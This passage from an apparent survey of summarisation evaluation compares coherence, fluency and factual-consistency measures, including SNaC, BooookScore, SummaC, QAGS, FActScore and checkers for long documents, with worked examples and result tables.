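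Steen and Markert demonstrated this with two deliberately absurd measures. The first counts the capital letters in a summary. The second gives a summary 1 if its system was built on a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and 0 otherwise. At system level, these measures correlated with the experts' coherence scores at 0.42 and 0.58 (Kendall's tau), while the best of the standard metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tested reached only 0.40. The second measure does well because five of the 17 systems used pretrained transformers, and all five were among the top seven for coherence. Part of the advantage came from the way tau handles ties. When Steen and Markert broke the ties with small random numbers, the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.37, which is still respectable for measures that don't use sentence order.

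To solve this, they compared only summaries from the same system, so a measure gains nothing by detecting which system wrote a summary. For each of the 17 systems, they correlated a measure's scores with the human scores over that system's 100 summaries, and then averaged the results. The average correlations for the two absurd measures fell to about zero. The table shows Kendall's tau for some of the serious measures, with a single expert for comparison.

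| Coherence measure | System level | Same article, different systems | Same system, different articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle classifier, trained on newspaper articles | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shuffle classifier, trained on reference summaries | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| BARTScore (probability of the summary, given the source) | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| GRUEN (mixture of grammar, repetition and similarity checks) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
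| SumQE (trained on DUC ratings) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| One SummEval expert | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Several measures perform well at system level, but none does within a system. Ignoring ties, the best within-system figure of 0.26 means the measure orders 63% of pairs correctly, compared with about 88% for the expert. The second round of rating somewhat inflates the expert's figure, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The system-level figures are imprecise because they rest on only 17 systems. For example, the classifier's figure of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.92.

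The within-system test matters most to someone who wants to generate several summaries of the same article and keep the most coherent one. But SummEval has only one summary per system for each article, so the test compares summaries of different articles. A measure can therefore also fail because some articles are harder to summarise coherently than others.

GRUEN ranks systems well on coherence mostly by measuring other things. When Steen and Markert gave it reference summaries and shuffled copies of them, it scored the original higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Its system-level correlation of 0.72 came almost entirely from a grammar classifier and a penalty for repeated wording, which reach 0.71 without the other components. Neither depends on sentence order, but the systems with better grammar and less repetition also happened to write more coherent summaries.

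To find this kind of bias, Steen and Markert looked at pairs of summaries in which the weaker system had written the better one. A coherence measure should rank these pairs correctly too, but a measure that favours one system will get them wrong whenever that system is the stronger one. GRUEN and BARTScore both ranked BART's summaries above almost all others, even where the experts disagreed. This is unsurprising for BARTScore, which uses BART to compute its scores.

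The results also suggest why some shuffle-trained models fail on real summaries. The usual training compares an original with its own shuffled copy, which has the same words and length, so nothing in the training puts different texts on a common scale. One such model distinguished original reference summaries from shuffled ones 84% of the time, but it tended to score longer texts higher even when they were the shuffled ones, and its correlation within systems was 0.08. The two shuffle classifiers in the table were trained to label one text at a time as shuffled or not, which requires one standard for all texts. The entity grid had a more basic problem. In 18% of SummEval's summaries, no two sentences mention the same entity in the same words, so the grid has no transitions to use.

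### Marking faults where they occur

Another approach is to drop the overall score and have readers mark each fault in the text, which matters more as summaries get longer. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNaC*, asked three crowd workers to rate the coherence of 100 book summaries, each over 500 words, from 1 to 5. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.19, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers on SummEval's short news summaries. A single score also doesn't show whether a rater objected to a sudden change of scene on the first page or a confusing name on the last.

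SNaC therefore divides a summary into segments of two to four sentences. An annotator reads a segment together with everything before it, highlights each faulty stretch of text (a span), and gives it one of seven labels. Four labels are for coherence errors:

- **New character without introduction.** A summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* brings in "Mr. Lorry" without saying who he is.
- **Missing reference to an event or object.** A summary mentions "her husband's suicide" as if the reader already knew about it.
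- **Abrupt scene transition.** The story jumps from Miss Manette's search for her father to Mr. Darnay's trial.
- **Inconsistency.** A statement contradicts something earlier in the summary.

The other three labels cover language errors: repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and pronouns with an unclear referent. Goyal and colleagues put unclear pronouns in this group because these rarely prevented readers from following the story, so the sub-aspect of clear reference is split between the two groups.

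Three of the researchers annotated ten summaries, and 11 trained crowd workers annotated another 150, with three workers on each. The book summaries came from two versions of GPT-3 and the film script summaries from a BART-based system, and they averaged 35 to 40 sentences. Together, the annotators marked about 9,600 spans in 6,600 sentences. Each summary contained roughly 30 coherence errors of varying severity.

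Agreement was much better than for overall ratings. On whether a segment contained any coherence error at all, alpha was 0.69 for the crowd workers and 0.90 for the experts. But agreement that something is wrong is easier than agreement on what is wrong. The table gives alpha for individual words that annotators marked with each type of error:

| Coherence error | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
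| New character without introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Abrupt scene transition | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Missing reference to an event or object | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Some of the disagreement in the last two rows is about where a span begins and ends, and correcting for that raises the crowd's figures to 0.22 and 0.21. The rest arises partly because readers differ in how much explanation they need. Individual workers also missed many errors, although those they marked were usually real. Goyal and colleagues therefore combined the marks of all three workers, which finds more errors but also includes objections raised by only one worker.

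The spans also show which errors affect an overall coherence rating. Goyal and colleagues compared workers' marks with the same workers' ratings from 1 to 5 and found that the ratings correlated at −0.34 with the number of language errors, but at only −0.26 with the number of coherence errors. Abrupt scene transitions had almost no effect. Workers who thought they were rating coherence were thus influenced at least as much by grammar and repetition as by coherence errors.

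A model trained on SNaC's annotated spans did about as well as a single annotator at finding characters who had not been introduced, the clearest type of error. It found 81% of them and the annotator found 71%, though more of the model's marks were wrong. Goyal and colleagues did not turn the error counts into a score because they considered the severity of an error too subjective and too dependent on how the summary would be used.

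### BooookScore

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, did take that step for summaries of whole books. They chose 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. Their version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so they divided each book into chunks and used two methods to summarise it. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately and then merges the summaries in stages. In incremental updating, it reads the chunks in order and revises a single summary after each one.

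Four experienced proofreaders read the resulting summaries without the books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They made 1,193 annotations, 840 on the incremental summaries and 353 on the hierarchical ones. The researchers sorted the annotations into eight types. The examples in the table come from a summary of one novel, and the rates are errors per 100 sentences.

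| Error type | Example | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A "mysterious man" appears, and the summary never identifies him. | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | The hero is captured on a mission to find Caeli, whose fate is left open. | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | He questions Callista about an investigation, with no reason why she would know of it. | 2.75 | 1.21 |
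| Discontinuity | The story switches to another character's point of view without warning. | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The funding of a school roof comes up twice as if it were new. | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A chase on a pier has no bearing on the plot. | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | The hero's brother marries a woman who seems to be their mother. | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | "Despite her love" appears where the sense requires "because of". | 0.82 | 0.71 |

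The three kinds of omission make up 65% of the errors in the incremental summaries and 57% in the hierarchical ones, while language errors make up only about 4% and 6%, respectively. Shuffling sentences would produce none of these omissions, which supports the suspicion that shuffle tests train models on the wrong faults.

BooookScore, the automatic version, has GPT-4 do the proofreaders' work. For each sentence, GPT-4 receives the whole summary, the sentence to check, the definitions of the eight error types and two fully annotated example summaries. It either reports no confusion or writes a question and names the type of error. The score is the share of sentences without an error:

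BooookScore = (sentences in which GPT-4 finds no error) ÷ (all sentences in the summary)

If GPT-4 finds errors in 3 of 20 sentences, the score is 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85, usually written as 85. A sentence with two errors counts the same as one with a single error. This prevents double counting when two questions concern the same problem, but it gives a misplaced preposition the same weight as a missing plot event.

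To check the annotations, Chang and colleagues asked proofreaders who had not worked on the same summaries whether the marked text really was confusing. The proofreaders agreed with 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. The overall scores were also close. Incremental summaries scored 82.1 based on human marks and 82.4 based on GPT-4's, while hierarchical summaries scored 89.4 and 90.8. The types of error differed more, as GPT-4 reported more omissions than the proofreaders but fewer duplications and language errors. The check measured only precision, the share of marks that are justified. Nobody measured recall, the share of real errors that were marked, so these figures would not reveal a fault that both GPT-4 and the proofreaders tend to overlook.

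The scores clearly separated the 2023 models. With hierarchical merging, Claude 2 scored 91.1, GPT-4 89.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo 84.2, Mixtral 81.5 and a small LLaMA 2 model 72.4. With incremental updating, Claude 2 scored only 78.6 on chunks of about 2,000 tokens but 90.9 on chunks of 88,000 tokens. Much of the incoherence therefore came from repeated rewriting rather than the model's writing ability.

A high BooookScore does not mean that readers will prefer the summary. When proofreaders compared GPT-4's hierarchical and incremental summaries, they preferred the structure of the hierarchical one in 59% of pairs and that of the incremental one in 35%. On level of detail, they preferred the incremental one by 83% to 11%. Overall, they preferred the hierarchical one by only 54% to 44%. BooookScore may also discourage detail, since a summary that leaves out a minor character can't lose points for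 failing to introduce him. Claude 2's hierarchical summaries scored highest and were about a third shorter than GPT-4's, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it.

### Grammar checks and probability scores

Faults within a sentence are easier to detect automatically. One way is to train a classifier on sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, run it on each sentence of a summary, and average the results. The grammar component of GRUEN does this with training data from CoLA, a standard collection of labelled sentences. Such a classifier addresses grammar and, to some extent, completeness, but it does not measure how hard a correct sentence is to read.

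The other common method needs no labels. It uses the word probabilities from the shuffle test, but averages them so that long sentences are not penalised for their length:

fluency score = (log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word n)) ÷ n

Each P is the probability that a language model gives to a word after reading the words before it. Scores closer to zero mean more predictable text. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of this average, so lower is better. Laban and colleagues describe a variant for models such as BERT that hides each word in turn and predicts it from the words on both sides.

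The method detects bad grammar because ungrammatical sequences are rare in the model's training text. But correct wording can be rare too, and the formula treats both the same way. The three versions of a sentence below use invented probabilities. For simplicity, the four words other than the verb each have a probability of 0.2.

| Sentence | Probability of the verb | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
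| Repairs should take eight months. | 0.4 | −1.47 |
| Repairs should takes eight months. | 0.004 | −2.39 |
| Repairs should occupy eight months. | 0.002 | −2.53 |

The third sentence is correct, but it scores below the ungrammatical one because "occupy" is an unusual choice here. Names and figures also lower the score. "Harwick" is less predictable than "the town", so a precise summary can score lower than a vague one. Chang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 filled its book summaries with general remarks about the characters' resilience, and a probability score would probably rate such stock phrases highly. BARTScore's bias towards BART's own summaries is a related problem, because a model gives a high probability to the kind of text it would write.

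The evidence for scoring summaries by probability is weak. When Steen and Markert separated GRUEN's components, the grammar classifier alone had a system-level correlation of 0.57 with coherence ratings, while BERT's probability had 0.15. Because the test used coherence ratings, it may understate how well probability measures fluency. Goyal and colleagues used GPT-2 to flag improbable sentences as incoherent, and it did worse than every model they had trained for the task.

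SummEval's fluency ratings don't help much in choosing between evaluation methods. Of the metrics Fabbri and colleagues tested, METEOR's scores correlated best with the experts' fluency ratings, with a system-level tau of 0.61. METEOR matches a summary's words with those of the references, allowing for synonyms and different word endings, but it doesn't check grammar. Most systems were nearly tied on fluency, so the correlation probably reflects the systems' overall quality more than the quality of their sentences.

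### Summaries by current models

Fluency scores were already near the maximum in SummEval, and recent evaluations often no longer score fluency separately. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had people compare summaries of government reports on coherence, consistency and relevance, but not fluency. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) combined "Coherence & Fluency" into one rating that covers grammar, clarity and logical flow. These choices suggest that researchers don't expect grammar to distinguish current models, but they don't measure whether it does. A combined rating also can't show whether a summary scored low because its sentences were badly written or because they were badly ordered.

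The best recent evidence on coherence comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers rated the six summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing which one a person had written.

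The summaries still differed slightly in coherence, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers. In a smaller test on 120 sources, raters preferred the human summary to a model's 42% of the time on coherence, but 71% of the time on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. The coherence result also depended on the prompt, as human and model summaries tied at 50% when the models received only a one-sentence instruction to summarise.

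These ratings may not measure coherence as SummEval defines it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did not ask about fluency separately, and they interpret the models' lead on coherence as a sign that raters found the models' text more fluent. Their automatic measurements are consistent with this interpretation. The models used simpler sentences and followed the order of the source more closely, while consecutive sentences in the human summaries were more similar in meaning, which suggests closer links between them. If raters reward smooth sentences when asked about coherence, as SNaC's crowd workers did, the models' lead may partly reflect readability.

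The question is more open for long summaries. The novels in this study were long, but the models' summaries were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the main coherence figures are averages over all five kinds of source, which could hide a weakness on novels. BooookScore found large differences in coherence on book-length sources, but between models from 2023, most of which had to work in small chunks. Claude 2's improvement with larger chunks suggests that models able to read a whole book at once will avoid many of those errors. Omissions could well persist, because a model that has read the whole book can still mention a character such as Mr. Lorry without introducing him.

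## Factual consistency: checking each claim against the source

A summary is consistent if its source supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. If the Harwick news item gave the wrong cost for the repairs, a summary that repeated the figure would still be consistent, and correcting it would make the summary inconsistent.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but did not mention the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and a summary by an early GPT model both put the election in 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article.

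Maynez and colleagues call any unsupported content a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article mentioned him only as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds content from outside the source, such as the year 2016.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalise true additions, meaning correct statements that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with such additions "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as faulty, as SummEval does. They point out that most of summarisers' unsupported statements were wrong: in the BBC study, more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false,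 so a strict rule would seldom have penalised a true one. That figure is probably out of date, because the pretrained models in the study already had the highest share of true additions, and current models store far more knowledge. A better argument for the strict rule is that anyone with the source can apply it, whereas checking whether a statement is true takes further research.

### Types of factual error

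*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides factual errors into seven types. Three crowd workers read each sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries, decided whether the source supported it, and chose an error type if it did not. The summarized articles came from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

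The examples in the table are invented and use the Harwick news item. The last column gives each type's share of 449 errors in the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK, based on counts from *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation (predicate) | The action or relation | The council voted to demolish the bridge. | 8% |
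| Entity | A person or thing involved, or its attributes | The council voted to close the Station Road bridge. | 37% |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The bridge will close on 3 June. | 7% |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | Engineers found cracks in two supports. They voted on Monday to close the bridge. | 19% |
| Discourse link | The order of events or the logical link between them | The council voted to close the bridge, and engineers then found cracks. | 4% |
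| Out of article | Content is missing from the source | The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | 8% |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | The bridge cracks council had closing. | 14% |

The remaining 2% fit none of the types. Coreference and grammar errors make up a third of the total, and other schemes would put many of them in a different category. SNaC, for example, treats an unclear pronoun as a language error. Two studies of "consistency" can therefore report different error rates for the same summaries.

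Error rates also depend heavily on the dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one error in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries. One system that could copy words from the source made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries but in over 96% of its XSum summaries, where copying works badly. On XSum, out-of-article errors were the most common type, followed by entity errors. XSum summaries had no discourse errors because each is a single sentence.

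The pretrained models BERTSum and BART made errors in 23% and 27% of their CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 74% for an older neural system. They mainly reduced errors within sentences, so coreference and discourse-link errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

The workers' majority judgments agreed closely with an expert's, at 0.86 on a chance-corrected scale. Individual workers agreed less with one another, at 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error. In a pilot study, Pagnoni and colleagues had rated whole summaries on a Likert scale, but agreement was lower and the ratings did not show where the errors were.

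### Testing whether the source implies a sentence

Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is one way to automate the check. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In a consistency check, the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis.

Feeding in both texts whole works badly. Laban and colleagues tried it on a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the source, and the model gave a 0.91 probability that the source implied the whole summary. Developers train entailment models mostly on pairs of single sentences, so a full article is unlike anything in their training. The simpler version of SummaC therefore works with sentences:

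1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Pair every source sentence with every summary sentence, and have the model estimate the probability of entailment for each pair.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values over the summary.

Here are the probabilities for the same summary:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
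|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence lowered it. Without that sentence, the score would be 0.985.

A single high value can be a mistake by the model, so a second version of SummaC uses the whole distribution of values in each column and learns how much weight to give each range. Its balanced accuracy on six datasets was 74.4%, five points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a checker passes and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading on a dataset such as SummEval, where most summaries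 are consistent.

Checking sentence pairs can penalize a correct summary sentence that draws on several source sentences. "The bridge, which opened in 1931, will close because of cracks in two supports" is correct, but it combines three sentences of the Harwick item, and none of them implies it alone. SummaC would probably give it a low score. Using larger blocks of source text would help, but it would also bring back some of the problem with whole documents.

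Entailment checkers also vary in which errors they detect. Pagnoni and colleagues tested FactCC, which was trained on sentences corrupted by a program. After controlling for differences between systems, they found that its scores had a Pearson correlation with human judgements of 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum, and were nearly unrelated to discourse errors. DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words instead of whole sentences, did best on discourse errors.

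### Asking both texts the same questions

Another approach assumes that a consistent summary and its source will give the same answers to the same questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used this idea in QAGS:

1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the summary, and have a model write questions to which they are the answers. Keep 20 questions.
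2. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. Measure the word overlap between the two answers.
4. Average the overlap over all the questions.

The overlap measure, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Wang and colleagues give three questions about a summary of a rugby league report:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
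|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | (unanswerable) | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

These three questions alone would give a score of 0.33. The summary credited the try to the wrong player and said Ryan Hall had moved to Leeds, when he had been sent to the sin-bin. The answers to the third question match, although the question is faulty because the report mentions six matches without defeat, some of which could have been draws.

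Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. In the Harwick example, "eight months" and "eight weeks" share one of their two words, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.5. Correct answers can also score too low. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" mean the same thing but get 0.

In its first test, on 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best overlap metric. Its correlation on XSum was only 0.17, and later tests on other CNN/DailyMail summaries also found low correlations. Scialom and colleagues measured 0.20 on SummEval with their own version of QAGS, and Pagnoni and colleagues measured 0.13 on FRANK. Pagnoni and colleagues also found that QAGS missed discourse errors, probably because its questions are about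 people and things rather than the links between events.

QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source. Its precision score uses the questions from the summary, as QAGS does. Its recall score estimates whether the summary can answer the questions from the source, with more weight on the important ones. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either score is low.

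On SummEval, the full score correlated at 0.42 with the experts' consistency ratings, but precision alone correlated better, at 0.47. This makes sense because recall measures coverage, which belongs to relevance, so a short, accurate summary loses points on recall for facts it leaves out. Both methods remain in use, for example in *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation pipeline for languages with few resources.

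### The Cross-Examination Framework

Raha and colleagues replaced the older question-answering models with a large language model and the word overlap with fixed answers. The model writes ten questions from the source and ten from the summary, all of which have the answer "yes" in the text they come from. It then answers each question from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Three percentages follow:

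- Coverage = 100 − the percentage of source questions to which the summary gives "I don't know"
- Conformity = 100 − the percentage of source questions to which the summary gives "no"
- Consistency = 100 − the percentage of summary questions to which the source gives "I don't know"

"Consistency" is narrower here than in SummEval. Suppose that a summary of the Harwick item gives "eight weeks" for the repairs and adds that the bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day:

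| Question | Comes from | Answer in the other text | Score that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will buses use Station Road? | Source | I don't know | Coverage |
| Should repairs take eight months? | Source | No | Conformity |
| Does the bridge carry 9,000 vehicles a day? | Summary | I don't know | Consistency |
| Should repairs take eight weeks? | Summary | No | None |

Under these formulas, a false statement in the summary lowers a score only if one of the ten source questions covers the same fact, which is far from certain for a long article. Someone reading the answers would still see the mismatched question, so the framework may work better for finding errors than for scoring them.

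The questions are restricted to those with the answer "yes" because the model answers these more consistently. When Raha and colleagues had the model answer its own questions again from the same text, 99.4% of the "yes" questions kept their answer. When they also let it write questions that the text could not answer, it judged only 22% of those unanswerable the second time.

On FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries, mismatched questions pointed to 66% of the errors that people had marked. The rate was between 85% and 92% for relation, entity, circumstance and out-of-article errors, but only 41% for discourse links and 34% for coreference. Pronoun errors are easy to miss because the model must resolve a pronoun such as "they" before writing a question about it. If it picks the group that fits the facts, the question no longer contains the error. These rates don't account for false alarms.

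The framework also scored several recent models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. All the models had Consistency scores above 98.6, while Coverage ranged from 42 to 59. On these short news articles, the models rarely added unsupported content, so Consistency scores differed little between them.

### Splitting a summary into atomic claims

A single sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A yes-or-no verdict on such a sentence loses information, and a "partly supported" label leaves room for disagreement. FActScore therefore checks atomic claims, short statements that contain one piece of information each:

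1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Retrieve the passages of the knowledge source that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether the knowledge source supports the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

Min and colleagues applied this to biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity's search-based system scored 72%. For a summary, the source document takes Wikipedia's place. Here is the method applied to the inconsistent summary of the Harwick item from earlier, which gives "eight weeks" instead of "eight months":

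| Atomic claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Harwick council will close the Mill Street bridge. | Yes |
| The bridge will close on 3 May. | Yes |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports. | Yes |
| Repairs should take eight weeks. | No |
| Repairs should cost £4 million. | Yes |

The score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Judging whole sentences would give 0.5, because one of the two sentences contains an error, and judging the whole summary would give 0. Checking each claim also identifies the exact error. Since the checker looks at one claim at a time, clumsy writing elsewhere in the summary is unlikely to affect the result.

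The score depends on how finely the text is split, though. The third claim could be split into three: engineers found cracks, the cracks were in supports, and there were two supports. The same summary would then score 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9, so scores from different splitting methods are not comparable.

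The formula also rewards caution, since a summary that consists of one correct claim scores 1.0 however much it leaves out. Atomic units can also measure coverage, but that requires a second list of claims, from the source or a reference summary.

Some checkers use a stricter rule. *CLATTER* (2025) has a model check each component of a claim and reject the whole claim unless the source supports every component. Applied to whole summaries, this rule would reject both the summary above and one with five false claims.

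### Errors that splitting can hide or create

Splitting a summary into claims can remove the context that a claim needs. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be verifiable, and make sense without the surrounding text. These requirements can conflict. For example, "They will cost £4 million" is impossible to check alone. Replacing "They" with "The repairs to the Mill Street bridge in Harwick" makes the claim clear, but it then contains more than one fact. *TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict by splitting text into simple relations and attaching details such as time or place as qualifiers.

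A claim that reads well alone can still refer to the wrong person. Suppose a source says that engineer Ann Price inspected a bridge and engineer Tom Price resigned. The summary "Price inspected the bridge and resigned" splits into two claims, and the source seems to support both. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found this kind of error in paragraphs by four open-source models, which mixed up people or things with the same name. A version of FActScore that accounts for such ambiguity scored the models more than 10% lower than the original did.

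Splitting a text into claims can itself introduce errors. In *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 passages and found splitting problems in 11. These included five claims whose meaning had shifted slightly and two with an unresolved pronoun or similar reference. Correcting the problems changed the average score over all 120 passages by only 0.006. The effect was small in this one specialised subject, but splitting would probably cause more trouble in a story with many characters.

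The links between claims are harder to recover. "The council voted to close the bridge, and engineers then found cracks" splits into two true claims, neither of which contains the false order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested this with MontageLie, a benchmark of misleading accounts that a language model built by rearranging true statements. It measured AUC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen misleading one. FActScore reached 50%, the same as guessing, and a method that also checks the order of events reached only 65%. Real summaries seldom rearrange events as thoroughly as these artificial texts, but FActScore's result follows from its design, because every claim on its list is true.

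*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees a claim keeps its truth value when split. It also notes that a statement can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the words strictly imply.

Equal weighting also ignores how serious each error is. Suppose one summary gets one claim in five wrong, saying that the council will demolish the bridge, and scores 0.8. Another gets two details slightly wrong, giving three cracked supports instead of two and a cost of £4.1 million, and scores 0.6. The first would mislead readers far more. Min and colleagues state that their method assumes all claims are equally important. VetScore instead weights claims by risk, which is sensible for medical advice but requires someone to decide how much each kind of error matters.

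There is also only weak evidence that splitting claims improves accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with splitting each into two to four parts. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed results for several smaller checkers, and raised the cost two to four times. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation. On a dataset of rumours, splitting helped when each part came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence made the results worse.

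Leaving claims whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tended to accept a multi-part claim when the evidence supported only some of its parts. Locating errors and giving partial credit are better reasons to split claims than accuracy, since splitting does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate.

### Long sources and summaries by newer models

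In a long source, the evidence for one summary sentence may be spread across several distant passages. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) tested 11 checkers on four datasets of long documents. The largest, UniSumEval, contains 980 summaries of government reports, medical papers, stories, interviews and meetings, with average source lengths between about 1,000 and 6,300 words.

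The table gives results for six of the checkers. AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models trained for fact-checking, and Bespoke-MiniCheck is a larger one. FineSurE prompts a language model to judge each sentence and name the type of any error. The last three columns give the Pearson correlation between a checker's scores for whole summaries and the human scores, grouped by the kind of model that wrote the summaries.

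| Checker | Balanced accuracy on sentences | Older models' summaries | Open language models' summaries | Proprietary language models' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 62% | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 61% | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 72% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gemini | 71% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| FineSurE | 77% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

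About three in four of the sentences flagged by FineSurE, the best checker, were false alarms. Annotators had found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences, or 7%. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences, and its detection rates for the different error types imply that about 285 of those had real errors. It caught 73% of the errors and passed 83% of the correct sentences, but correct sentences were more than twelve times as common as faulty ones, so false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught. It caught 84% of entity errors but only 65% of out-of-article errors. To identify an out-of-article error, a checker has to establish that no passage in the source supports the claim, which is harder in a long document.

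The last column of the table is more worrying. On summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, only Gemini's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human ones, and it was just 0.14. Zhong and Litman attribute this to subtler errors. Another possible cause is that nearly all the summaries are almost free of errors, so their human scores hardly differ, which lowers the correlation even if the checker is as good as before. Raha and colleagues explain a low correlation in their own results this way. Both causes probably contribute, but we can't tell from the published correlations how much each one matters.

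Some of the missed errors do require inference across the source. One story begins with Starrett Blade trapped by a feared space pirate, and a GPT-3.5 summary called Blade a space pirate too. Later passages show that Blade hunts pirates, but only two of the checkers caught the mistake. Another summary called MAP a disease of ruminants, but the paper describes it as the cause of Johne's disease, which affects ruminants. Only GPT-4o and Gemini caught this error.

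Zhong and Litman tested several checkers that split summaries into atomic claims and found that they did no better than sentence-level checkers such as MiniCheck, and sometimes did worse. Even a correct list of claims is of little use if the checker can't find or combine the evidence for them.

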